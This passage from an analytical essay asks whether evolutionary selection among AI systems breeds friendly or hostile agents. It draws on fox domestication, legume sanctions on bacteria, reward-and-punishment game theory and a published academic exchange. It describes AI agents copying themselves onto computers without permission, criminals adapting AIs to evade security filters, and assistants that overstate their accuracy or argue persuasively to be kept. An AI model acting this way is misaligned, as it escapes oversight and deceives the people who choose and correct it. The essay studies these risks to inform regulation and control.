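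A plane crash, however, is easy to see and hurts the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that quietly misleads its owner's competitors benefits the customer and hurts other people. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity, and only strict regulation made safety profitable in that industry. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can fail in a huge number of ways and for reasons its engineers can't see.

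Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders normally work without understanding the mechanism behind the traits they select. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and although they sometimes got unwelcome results, such as poisonous potatoes, their selection was not blind. This is a fair point about selfishness, but it also means that breeders can get traits they never wanted. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Friendliness is harder to observe than a fluffy coat, because it depends on what an AI would do when nobody was watching.

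### Breeding foxes for friendliness

Dogs became tame over thousands of years, and nobody kept records. The best-known deliberate attempt to breed friendliness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to domesticate silver foxes at an institute in Novosibirsk. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the project from its early days and later led it, described the results in *American Scientist* in 1999.

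Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, from the age of one month until six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then graded the pup. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit. The friendliest, called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The foxes lived in cages, had only brief contact with people and received no training, so that any lasting change would come from inheritance instead of learning.

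The team typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed, or roughly one fox in eight. Elite foxes made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By the time of Trut's article, after 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80%. The team later bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

Breeders have a simple formula for how quickly a trait should respond:

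$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the chosen parents' average score and the population average. The *heritability*, $h^2$, is the proportion of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on, and $R$ is the improvement in the next generation's average. Trut reported that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively the foxes reacted to people. If we use that figure as the heritability, parents that score 2 points above average will raise the next generation's average by about 0.7 points. Exact copies of a program would inherit the full 2 points, so selection among AIs could work much faster than selection among foxes, at least until it ran out of variation.

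Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticized the experiment in 2020, arguing that its foxes were not wild to begin with. They traced the animals' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found that some farm foxes had been friendly and white-spotted long before Belyaev began. They mainly disputed a popular claim that selecting for tameness alone had also produced spotted coats, floppy ears and curly tails. The increase in friendliness under selection doesn't depend on that claim. But because the experiment started with foxes that had already adapted to captivity, it's poor evidence of how long it would take to tame a wild population.

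The foxes are still the best case for the selection argument. They show that people can select directly for friendly behaviour, using a crude test and without knowing which genes are responsible, and produce a large change that offspring inherit. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The foxes could not work out what the test was for or breed outside the farm, and the experimenters had no financial incentive to choose foxes that bit.

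The team also had to reject about seven in eight foxes in each generation, whatever their other merits. An AI company that followed the same policy would have to withdraw most of its products for not being friendly enough, including some that earned a lot of money. Even the fox farm struggled to maintain its control over breeding. In the 1990s, Trut's team ran so short of money for food and salaries that it had to cut the breeding herd from about 700 foxes to 100.

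### Breeders and ecosystems

The virus biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary theorist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of evolution in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AIs spread without such control, and their success depends on the open environment.

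The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral animals, and Boudry welcomes it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He takes the example of Tierra from their paper. Tierra is an artificial ecosystem inside a computer, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploit other programs have evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites. No human decides which programs survive, although the researchers keep the ecosystem sealed off.

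Müller and colleagues believe that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that researchers chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. An agent's performance on these tests largely determines whether it has descendants. By Müller and colleagues' definition, that makes the researchers breeders, even though a machine modifies the agents. Automation could still weaken the researchers' control in practice, since the thousands of versions that pass may go unread.

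In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the domestication analogy assumes central control. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so hobbyists, companies and competitors can all copy and modify the models cheaply and keep whatever suits them. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology."

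Boudry answers that domestication was never centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without any plan, and produced a great variety of crops and breeds. He thinks that varied selection criteria make AIs less likely to all evolve towards one selfish type.

When many people choose which AIs get copied, the effect of selection depends on how much their criteria have in common. Suppose a thousand people each choose between assistants. Half prefer formal ones and half prefer casual ones, but 70% of each group keep the assistant that flatters them. Both styles survive because the preferences for them cancel out, but the whole population of assistants becomes more flattering, although nobody intended this. Selection favors whatever most people reward, which may well be low cost or agreeable conversation rather than concern for humanity.

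Müller and colleagues also point out that selection acts at several stages. A developer may select for docility, then a social media platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to get past security filters. Boudry accepts this but objects to calling the result selfish, because when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes, we blame the companies' pursuit of profit, not the cigarettes' evolutionary interests.

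He may be right about the word, but it makes little difference to the selection argument. If criminals are domesticating AIs for crime, hostile AIs are spreading even though people control the copying. The hope was that people would reward cooperation with humans in general, but many breeders with different aims won't do that unless laws, customers or the owners of the computers force most of them to.

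### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers select cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar. Müller and colleagues argue that such traits don't affect whether people can control the organism. But developers will select AIs for intelligence, and humans can control other species because they are more intelligent. Repeatedly selecting the most intelligent AIs may therefore produce one that people can't control.

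Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the programs now easily beat the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. He believes a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Someone has to program it, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can be skilled without being ambitious, but they can act only on a chessboard and have no model of the people who run them, so they could hardly resist control even if they wanted to. An agent that writes software and negotiates with customers needs to understand computers and people, and those same skills would help it influence its own selection. Müller and colleagues' objection also applies to agents with no desire for dominance. If managers tend to keep the agents that argue most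 persuasively for being kept, persuasiveness will spread, and managers' decisions will depend less and less on their own judgement.

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which the same journal published in July 2026 with a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their *phenotype*, or observable characteristics. Tests of these characteristics are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent does something disastrous in one task out of a million, a trial of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If customers then give copies of the agent a hundred million tasks, they should expect about a hundred disasters.

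Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that breeders have always worked from phenotypes. The comparison is less comforting than he suggests, because a farmer who overlooks a rare defect loses an animal or a harvest, whereas a defect that an AI company overlooks is present in every copy of the model, and some of those copies may be running important systems.

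Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that where harm could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The 1992 Rio Declaration applied this principle to environmental damage. Boudry objects that it leaves out the harm caused by caution. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from pollution, because people burned fossil fuels instead.

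They are closer on policy, though, than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He also expects some AIs to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and accepts that imperfect attempts to contain them would favour the ones best at escaping. He compares the likely outcome to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He thinks people would need well-behaved AIs to hunt the feral ones, so a friendly population would be useful even after control had partly failed.

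### Is selfishness the danger?

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller's team argue mainly about whether evolution will make AIs selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that focus in "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous", a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*.

There are two good reasons to look beyond selfishness. First, Hendrycks's definition ignores intentions, so the friendly foxes count as selfish for licking the experimenters, since licking got them selected. Second, a trait can be harmful even if no human or machine is pursuing it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a market that charged agents for the length of their output. This produced a population that gave short and mostly wrong answers, although the agents did not know what the market rewarded.

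This affects Boudry's best argument about deception. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, he says a deceptive language model has no stake in its own deception, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings does have a stake, since birds that fall for the trick leave it alive to reproduce. But deception can also help a chatbot's prompt or template get copied. If customers keep the assistants that overstate their accuracy, the prompts that cause overstatement will spread. Like the moth, the assistant needs no drives or sense of self for this to happen.

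People can therefore have complete control over copying and still breed a harmful population, if harm is correlated with what they reward.

### The objection from exact copying

A different objection to the first premise is that AIs may not vary enough to evolve if they copy themselves perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, made a related argument about other technologies in a 2007 blog post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*.

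Yudkowsky argued that corporations compete and die but barely evolve, because a new company need not resemble the one it came from. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who cannot divide in two when it founds a subsidiary. If the resemblance fades within a few generations, the effects of selection cannot accumulate. Tiny self-replicating machines, by contrast, could copy their instructions so accurately that there would be hardly any differences for selection to act on. Designers could even encrypt the instructions, so that a single error would scramble them all and the machine wouldn't work.

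AI systems avoid the problem Yudkowsky saw in corporations. A company whose employees were AI agents could give a subsidiary exact copies of all of them, including the boss, and the subsidiary would continue to resemble its parent. Competition between such firms might then produce more cumulative evolution than competition between firms with human staff.

The nanodevice argument applies better, because a weight file is easy to copy exactly and a stray error would rarely improve it. An advanced AI with settled goals also wouldn't want its successors to have different ones, so it would probably check them. Boudry and Friederich ask more broadly why a superintelligent AI would submit to slow, bumbling, blind evolution when it could design its own successors. They think AIs would direct their own development even without human control.

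AIs vary mainly because developers train different models on purpose and users rewrite prompts, adjust weights and merge models, not because of copying errors. Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, observes that selection in machine learning "operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. That is a good reason to expect AIs to lack an animal's instincts, but they still vary, because different parameters and training procedures produce systems that behave differently. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", because AIs would not have to wait for lucky mutations.

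An AI that copies itself perfectly can still displace another that does the same. Suppose that two AIs preserve their goals perfectly and start with equal shares of the computers. One spends some of its income on helping people, so its computing capacity grows by a factor of 1.8 each round, while the other reinvests everything and doubles its capacity. After 20 rounds, the helpful AI has about 11% of the total. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that intelligently designed code is still subject to selection, because some of it ends up with more copies.

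An AI can choose its own successors but not its rivals' successors. Only an AI with no rivals, or a group that had agreed to stop competing, could escape selection altogether.

Exact copying limits how far selection can go, because selection can make the friendliest existing variant universal but cannot create a friendlier one. If friendliness follows a bell curve across variants, the friendliest of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the friendliest of a million about 4.9. Selection among foxes was less limited, because each mating combined genes from two parents and could produce pups friendlier than either. People who wanted to breed friendlier AIs would have to keep creating new variants, some of which would be worse.

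If friendly AIs came to predominate, they would stay friendly as long as they copied themselves exactly and no hostile rivals remained or arrived. The objection therefore weakens both the idea that evolution will gradually turn good AIs bad and the hope of gradually breeding better ones.

### Where current practices fit

Much of today's AI development looks like breeding, but with several breeders who have different aims. The next table sorts some examples by who decides what to copy.

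| Practice | Who decides what to copy | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a model only through its own service | The company, influenced by customers and regulators | Breeder |
| Researchers run the Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers, through the tests they set | Breeder |
| Users modify and share open-weight models and agent templates | Many users with different criteria | Many breeders, with no overall control |
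| Criminals adapt AIs to avoid security filters | The criminals | Breeder with harmful aims |
| Programs compete in Tierra | Nobody, once the program is running | Ecosystem inside a sealed computer |
| An agent copies itself to other machines without permission | The agent, until people stop it | A possible start of an open ecosystem |

The case in the last row is no longer hypothetical. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. Müller and colleagues note that these abilities came from ordinary training rather than evolution, but would allow evolution without human control to begin.

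AIs that can copy themselves would not form an ecosystem unless the copies also survived and met Lewontin's conditions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check whether agents can create new instances on their own; whether their prompts, memories or code persist in successors; whether anything generates new variants; whether rewards or competition favour some variants over others; and whether the agents can reach outside resources such as web browsers and cloud servers.

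Ordinary commercial agents already meet several of the conditions for selection. Developers revise their prompts and tools, customers keep the successful agents, and many agents can use the web. But they usually cannot launch and maintain copies of themselves. Rana and Singh also point to Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. An agent using it both persists and varies, so letting it rent its own servers would be a much bigger step than letting an agent that never changes do so.

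Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own, and would require developers to record each agent's lineage, including its prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings. These records would give regulators the information about lineage that Brin's identity system leaves out. But the rules would be hard to enforce against someone running downloaded weights at home.

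Loss of control can also be partial or temporary. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in nature, yet many populations have returned to it. AIs bred for people's convenience may be similarly bad at surviving without paid-for servers and maintenance. For now, that dependence gives people some power even over AIs whose copying they don't directly control, because whoever runs the servers can refuse to host them.

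According to the HUN-REN release, Müller and colleagues recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Belyaev's team had roughly that kind of control over its foxes, but nobody has it over open-weight models. A developer who removes a model from its own website cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

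## When reward and sanction favour friendly agents

Even if people control the copying of AIs and want friendly ones to spread, the selection argument also needs its third premise, that rewards and sanctions outweigh whatever AIs gain by being hostile. Whether they do depends on the size of that gain, the size of the incentives and how often the judges are right about an agent.

### A threshold for friendly agents

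A small model with invented numbers shows how these quantities combine. Each agent leaves one successor per generation by default. A hostile agent leaves $g$ more, because it takes opportunities that a friendly one would refuse, such as the profitable crimes in Hendrycks's story about the careless company. Judges then examine every agent. If they think it is friendly, they give it more computing power and it leaves $r$ more successors. If they think it is hostile, they sanction it and it leaves $s$ fewer.

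The judges make mistakes. Their *detection rate*, $p$, is the share of hostile agents that they judge hostile. Their *false-alarm rate*, $q$, is the share of friendly agents that they judge hostile. The average fitnesses of friendly agents ($w_F$) and hostile agents ($w_H$) are therefore

$$w_F = 1 + (1-q)r - qs$$

$$w_H = 1 + g + (1-p)r - ps$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$w_F - w_H = (p-q)(r+s) - g$$

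so friendly agents spread if $(p-q)(r+s)$ is greater than $g$. The sum $r+s$ is what an agent has at stake when the judges examine it, and $p-q$ measures how well they tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose that a good verdict adds 0.10 successors, a bad one takes away 0.40, and hostility itself adds 0.10. The judges catch 60% of hostile agents and wrongly accuse 10% of friendly ones. Then $(p-q)(r+s)$ is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, well above the 0.10 gained from hostility. Friendly agents have a fitness of 1.05 and hostile agents 0.90. If friendly agents start as 10% of the population, they reach 90% in about 29 generations.

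If the judges catch only 20% of hostile agents, the same incentives are worth 0.05. Hostile fitness rises to 1.10, and the friendly agents dwindle. The break-even detection rate is 30%. The table adds two policies with the same total stake, one using only sanctions and the other using only rewards.

| Policy | Detection rate | Friendly fitness | Hostile fitness | Friendly share after 29 generations |
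|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0.10, sanction 0.40 | 60% | 1.05 | 0.90 | 91% |
| Reward 0.10, sanction 0.40 | 20% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3% |
| Sanction 0.50 only | 60% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Reward 0.50 only | 60% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 73% |

Rewards and sanctions affect the threshold only through their sum, so one can replace the other. Friendly agents spread slightly more slowly when the rewards are large, because everyone then grows quickly, including the 40% of hostile agents that the judges miss. This reduces the ratio of friendly to hostile fitness.

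Larger rewards and sanctions can make up for poor judgement, but only to a point. With a detection rate of 20% and a reward of 0.10, the sanction would have to exceed 0.90, which is close to deleting every agent the judges suspect, including a tenth of the friendly ones. If the judges accuse both kinds equally often, no incentive is large enough. If hostile agents are better than friendly ones at making a good impression, $p-q$ is negative and larger incentives make friendly agents disappear sooner.

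Among other simplifications, the model treats the gain from hostility as fixed, but a swindler does better among trusting agents than among other swindlers. Suppose the gain is instead 0.3 times the friendly share of the population. With the original incentives, friendly agents would then spread only until they made up about 83% of the population, where the gain reaches 0.25, and hostile agents would persist as the other 17%.

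The model also assumes that friendly agents always have friendly successors and hostile agents always have hostile ones. If retraining turned 2% of friendly agents' successors hostile in each generation, and never the reverse, the friendly share would settle at 86% instead of approaching 100%. The model leaves out chance too, whereas *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) deals with finite populations, in which a strategy can spread or vanish by luck.

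Other omissions matter more for AI. No agent in the model changes its conduct to avoid a sanction, so there is no incentive effect and no third type of agent that is hostile but evades detection. People also control everything that growth depends on, so no agent has resources of its own. Finally, the model leaves out the resources needed to judge and reward agents.

### Why rewards become expensive

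Rewards and sanctions differ most on the last of these omissions. With the original detection and false-alarm rates, the judges would reach the following verdicts on 100 agents.

| Friendly agents | Agents to reward | Agents to sanction | Friendly agents among those sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 55 | 1 |
| 50 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 90 | 85 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

As friendly agents spread, the judges have to give more rewards and impose fewer sanctions. A policy based on rewards therefore takes the most resources once it has succeeded, and people have to keep providing them for as long as hostile agents remain or could arrive.

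In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) worked out how an institution with a limited budget should use reward and sanction. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others do. Their players play a *public goods game* in groups of five. Each player can put 1 unit into a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back 0.4 from its own unit and so loses 0.6 by contributing, but all five are better off if everyone contributes than if nobody does. Game theorists call the contributors *cooperators* and the others *defectors*.

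The institution can split its budget equally among the cooperators in a group as a reward, or spend it on penalties for the defectors. In a group of five, a lone cooperator collects the whole reward, but if all five cooperate, each gets a fifth. Penalties are strongest when defectors are rare, because a budget that has little effect on five defectors can do serious harm to one.

With a moderate budget, rewards alone lead to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Penalties alone lead either to full cooperation or to none, depending on how many players cooperate at the start. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is to reward while cooperators are rare and then switch abruptly to penalties. If a unit of budget changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether it is spent on rewards or penalties, the switch should come when half the population cooperates,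 or earlier if penalties have more effect.

By their formulas, rewards alone need a budget of 0.60 units per player to bring about full cooperation, and so do penalties alone if they are to work from any starting point. Combining rewards and penalties needs about 0.31. If a single defector appears in a fully cooperative population, restoring full cooperation through rewards costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as through penalties, because the institution has to pay the whole population to put one player at a disadvantage.

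Chen and colleagues quote an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. If an arts fund needs donations from only 5% of people, it can print the donors' names in a programme, and it would be silly to punish the other 95%. When nearly everyone has to comply, as with paying taxes, it makes more sense to penalise the few who don't.

For AI, this suggests subsidising friendly agents while they are rare and relying on sanctions later. But sanctions take few resources only when there are few agents to punish, and false alarms keep that number up. In the last row of the table, no hostile agents are left, yet the judges still punish ten of every hundred agents. Chen and colleagues found that their ranking of the policies held even when players and institutions made errors, but even the best available policy can punish many innocent agents.

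The institution also needs to know when to switch. It can count the agents that cooperate, but this may be a poor guide to how many are friendly.

### Who pays for punishment

Chen and colleagues give their institution a budget and no competitors. When they made all players share its costs equally, the results didn't change, because cooperators and defectors paid the same amount. A tax on AI companies could work this way. But Brin wants AIs to police one another, and then some agents bear the burden of enforcement while others avoid it.

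*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes a *second-order free-rider problem*, in which everyone wants cooperation to be rewarded but would prefer someone else to provide the incentives. In *CoopEval*, a set of tests for AI agents, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count even players that always cooperate as free riders, because they never give up any of their own payoff to punish anyone.

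*Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) showed that harmless free riders of this kind can undo punishment altogether. In one of its examples, each of two players can pay 1 to send the other a gift worth 3. Each can then pay another 1 to impose a fine of 2 on a partner who sent nothing. If everyone sends gifts and at least half of them would punish a partner who didn't, no one gains by stopping.

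Cooperation can still collapse, because the punishers' share is unstable. While everybody sends gifts, there is nobody to punish, so punishers and non-punishers do equally well and their shares drift at random. Now and then a few defectors appear. Fining them lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of the other cooperators, so the punishers' share falls slightly. Eventually it drops below half, and the next defectors take over.

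Reputation can keep punishers from dying out. Suppose that players sometimes learn whether a partner punishes, and that some cooperators keep the gift when they know they won't be punished. A known punisher then has an advantage. The population has two stable states, one in which everyone gives and punishes and one in which nobody does either, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts.

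This solution depends on cooperators who cheat when it is safe, which friendly agents, as defined here, would not do. In a population of friendly agents, a reputation for punishing would therefore bring no benefit, and the share of punishers would again drift. Friendly agents might still punish because they care about the victims, but the model gives no reason to expect selection to maintain this behaviour.

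Rewards do worse in this game, where a player who receives a gift can give up some of its own payoff to return part of the gift's value. Without reputation, giving dies out. With reputation, the population cycles. Players who give and reward lose ground to players who give but don't reward. Those lose to players who do neither, who in turn lose to players who give nothing but are known to reward gifts. Once such players are common, giving becomes beneficial to the giver again. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that punishing "works much better than rewarding" and that reputation is essential for both. Their result supports Brin's view that AIs need lasting identities before anything else.

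An institution could instead give punishers a bonus. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, tested this in simulations with four kinds of player: defectors, plain cooperators, cooperators who give up some of their score to punish defectors, and cooperators who give up some of their score to reward other cooperators. They placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played against its four neighbours and tended to copy those that scored higher. An outside institution could give a bonus to any of the cooperative kinds.

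Bonuses for plain cooperators achieved nothing, and in some runs cooperation collapsed even sooner than without them. Bonuses for punishers, or for punishers and rewarders together, worked best. The payoffs suggest that the bonus for plain cooperators was too small, since it was only 1 point and a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. The same point given to a punisher can offset the points lost by punishing, and the fines then discourage defection. In another version of the model, where players can meet anyone, the bonus seems to exactly cancel the gain from defecting, and it does draw the population towards plain cooperation.

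When punishing cost 0.6 points and the fine was 0.4 or 1 point, cooperation fell almost to zero under every bonus scheme, even when the bonus went to punishers. It recovered under the best schemes when the fine was 3 points.

These results favour Brin's plan to reward AIs for reporting misconduct over one that simply rewards them for behaving well. But Nguyen and colleagues built their punishers to be cooperative, whereas Brin's payments could also go to hostile agents.

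Punishment is also wasteful, because one player gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's and nobody gains. This is why Nguyen and colleagues find that punishers do most for cooperation while rewarders do more for total welfare. People who want to prevent a catastrophe would probably accept some waste, but if hostile conduct is merely a nuisance, they might prefer a somewhat less cooperative population with higher total welfare.

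The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses of experiments with people in which both rewards and punishments increased cooperation. Some studies found punishment more efficient, while others found rewards more efficient, partly because groups earn more in total under rewards. In an experiment by Martin Nowak's group at Harvard and colleagues in Stockholm, the people who used costly punishment most earned less, according to Medical Xpress' *Punishment does not earn rewards or cooperation, study finds* (2008).

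A good reputation could make up for this if others preferred to deal with punishers. Yet *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* reports that people think poorly of punishment, whatever the non-cooperator's motives. AI agents need not share that attitude, but customers choosing between agents might, and an agent that keeps reporting its business partners could lose work.

### Punishing the wrong agents

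Chen and colleagues leave out incentives that reward defectors or punish cooperators, since these only make matters worse. Real enforcers can't rule them out so easily. The simplest case is a false alarm. In the invented example, a friendly agent loses 0.05 successors on average to false alarms, because a tenth of the time it incurs the sanction of 0.40 and misses the reward of 0.10. Hostile agents can also file false reports, either to retaliate or to get rid of a competitor, which raises $q$ even if the judges' only mistake is believing the report.

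An institution may also punish the agents that help it enforce cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues note that authorities sometimes regard private punishment as vigilantism and private rewards as bribery. When the institution in their model fined the punishers and rewarders, cooperation and welfare both fell. Fining the defectors was the only penalty that worked consistently. A well-meaning marketplace could make this mistake by banning agents that complain too often.

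Another problem is conduct that looks bad but does more good than harm. The computer scientist The Anh Han, who also worked on the simulations with four kinds of player, has studied this in a model of AI developers. Companies or research teams compete, and selection occurs because teams copy the approach of more successful ones.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which two teams race for a large prize. Each team can take safety precautions or skip them to go faster, but a team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges of risk.

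| Risk of disaster | Better for the teams as a whole | What spreads without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

If all teams skip precautions, each earns 1.5 times as much, provided that it avoids disaster. Skipping them therefore benefits the group only if the chance of avoiding disaster is above two-thirds. But a reckless team does even better against a careful one, because it takes the whole prize. Recklessness therefore keeps spreading until the risk of disaster reaches 78%, far above the one-third at which it becomes bad for the group.

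Han and colleagues then add careful teams that slow down reckless rivals, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but lose some speed themselves. In the middle range, this generally reduces recklessness. It can do so even when punishers lose as much speed as their targets, because if both come to a standstill, the reckless team doesn't get the prize. In the lowest range, however, very efficient punishment also suppresses risks that were worth taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

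Rewards avoid that problem. In this version, careful teams help other careful teams go faster. These helpers remain rare because careful teams that accept help and give none always outcompete them. They are still useful, because they can displace reckless teams before ordinary careful teams replace them. In the middle range, punishment usually works at least as well as reward, except when helping burdens the giver heavily but benefits the receiver much more.

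Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high. The later paper *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses the same race to argue for a third option, letting teams make binding safety commitments in advance.

This advice is in tension with "first carrot, then stick". Chen and colleagues would switch from rewards to penalties when cooperation becomes common, whereas Han and colleagues would choose according to risk. If an AI could do irreversible damage, it would be hard to defend spending the whole budget on rewards while most agents were hostile, even if that was the cheapest way to increase the share of friendly agents. The two models address different questions. The public goods game is used to study how to make cooperators spread, and it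 doesn't include the possibility of a disaster in the meantime.

The race model is also optimistic in assuming that a disaster ruins the team that took the risk, which partly penalises recklessness even without sanctions. If an AI agent causes a disaster that harms other people but not itself, it keeps its gains, and any penalty has to come from sanctions.

### How soybeans sanction bacteria

Plants appear to practise selection by sanction. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called *rhizobia* in small lumps on their roots, known as nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen uses energy that the bacteria could spend on growth. Several strains usually live on one plant, so a strain that fixed nothing could rely on the others to supply the plant. Such strains are common in some soils, yet they have not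 replaced the cooperative ones, even though they save energy for growth.

In 2003, biologists tested whether soybeans prevent this by treating unproductive bacteria worse. They used ordinary rhizobia rather than a cheating strain, and made them unproductive by replacing the air around them with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only traces of nitrogen. This cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1% of normal.

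The team forced rhizobia to stop fixing nitrogen in whole plants (11 pairs), in one half of a plant's roots (12 plants), and in single nodules (six runs). In each case, rhizobia in normal air grew to larger numbers. Stopping nitrogen fixation reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about half.

The half-root and single-nodule versions matter most because productive and unproductive nodules were on the same plant. The plant as a whole was not short of nitrogen, yet the unproductive nodules ended up smaller. Within 48 hours they also had less oxygen inside, and their outer layers let less oxygen through. The plant controls this barrier, so it probably penalises unproductive nodules by cutting off their oxygen supply. The researchers considered whether the bacteria had lacked nitrogen for their own growth, but calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have been enough for them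 to quadruple during the ten-day single-nodule experiment.

Halving fitness is a very strong sanction. If real cheats fared equally badly and gained nothing elsewhere, a nitrogen-fixing strain could go from 10% to 90% of the population in six or seven plant generations. The experiment measured the difference in fitness on which selection would act, but it could not show one strain replacing another because all the bacteria belonged to the same strain.

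The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* cautions that the evidence is clearer that legumes form more and larger nodules with preferred strains than that they actively penalise poor nodules. Later work does support penalties in some species. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) repeated the argon treatment and also tested mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. They found that the plant, a relative of alfalfa, shuts down functions that support the bacteria and activates its defences.

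Pea plants sanction rhizobia by a relative standard. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) used three strains that were genetically identical except for differences affecting nitrogen fixation: a good one, a mediocre one that fixed about 30% as much nitrogen, and one that fixed none. The plants sanctioned the mediocre strain when it shared a plant with the good one, but not when it shared a plant with the one that fixed none.

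In the company's review of its ten assistants, selection stopped once every assistant passed. Under a relative standard, judges always penalise the worst agents on offer, so selection continues and the standard rises as the population improves. The disadvantage is that a mediocre agent is safe as long as its competitors are worse.

Underwood and colleagues also looked at nodules that contained both the good strain and the useless one. More than a fifth of nodules can house several strains. The plant treated the whole mixed nodule, including the good strain, as a bad one. A useless strain therefore gains little by sharing a nodule with a good one, but the good strain suffers because of the useless one. A friendly agent would suffer in the same way if regulators shut down its whole team or server because they could not tell which agent had done the damage.

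Legumes have an easier task than people who judge AIs, because the plant's response depends on how much nitrogen it gets, not on the bacteria's dispositions. The bacteria also depend on the plant for oxygen while they live in the nodule. People can copy this arrangement where they want a measurable service from an AI and control something it can't do without, but friendliness is not a measurable service.

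The ability to sanction can also weaken over time. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* describes a comparison of six soybean varieties representing 60 years of breeding. The researchers grew each variety with a mixture of good and bad rhizobia. The newer varieties produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the yield they could reach with good bacteria alone. Breeders were selecting for other traits and presumably did not intend to reduce the plants' ability to benefit from mixed rhizobia, but that ability seems to have declined.

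## Cooperation among AIs and cooperation with humans

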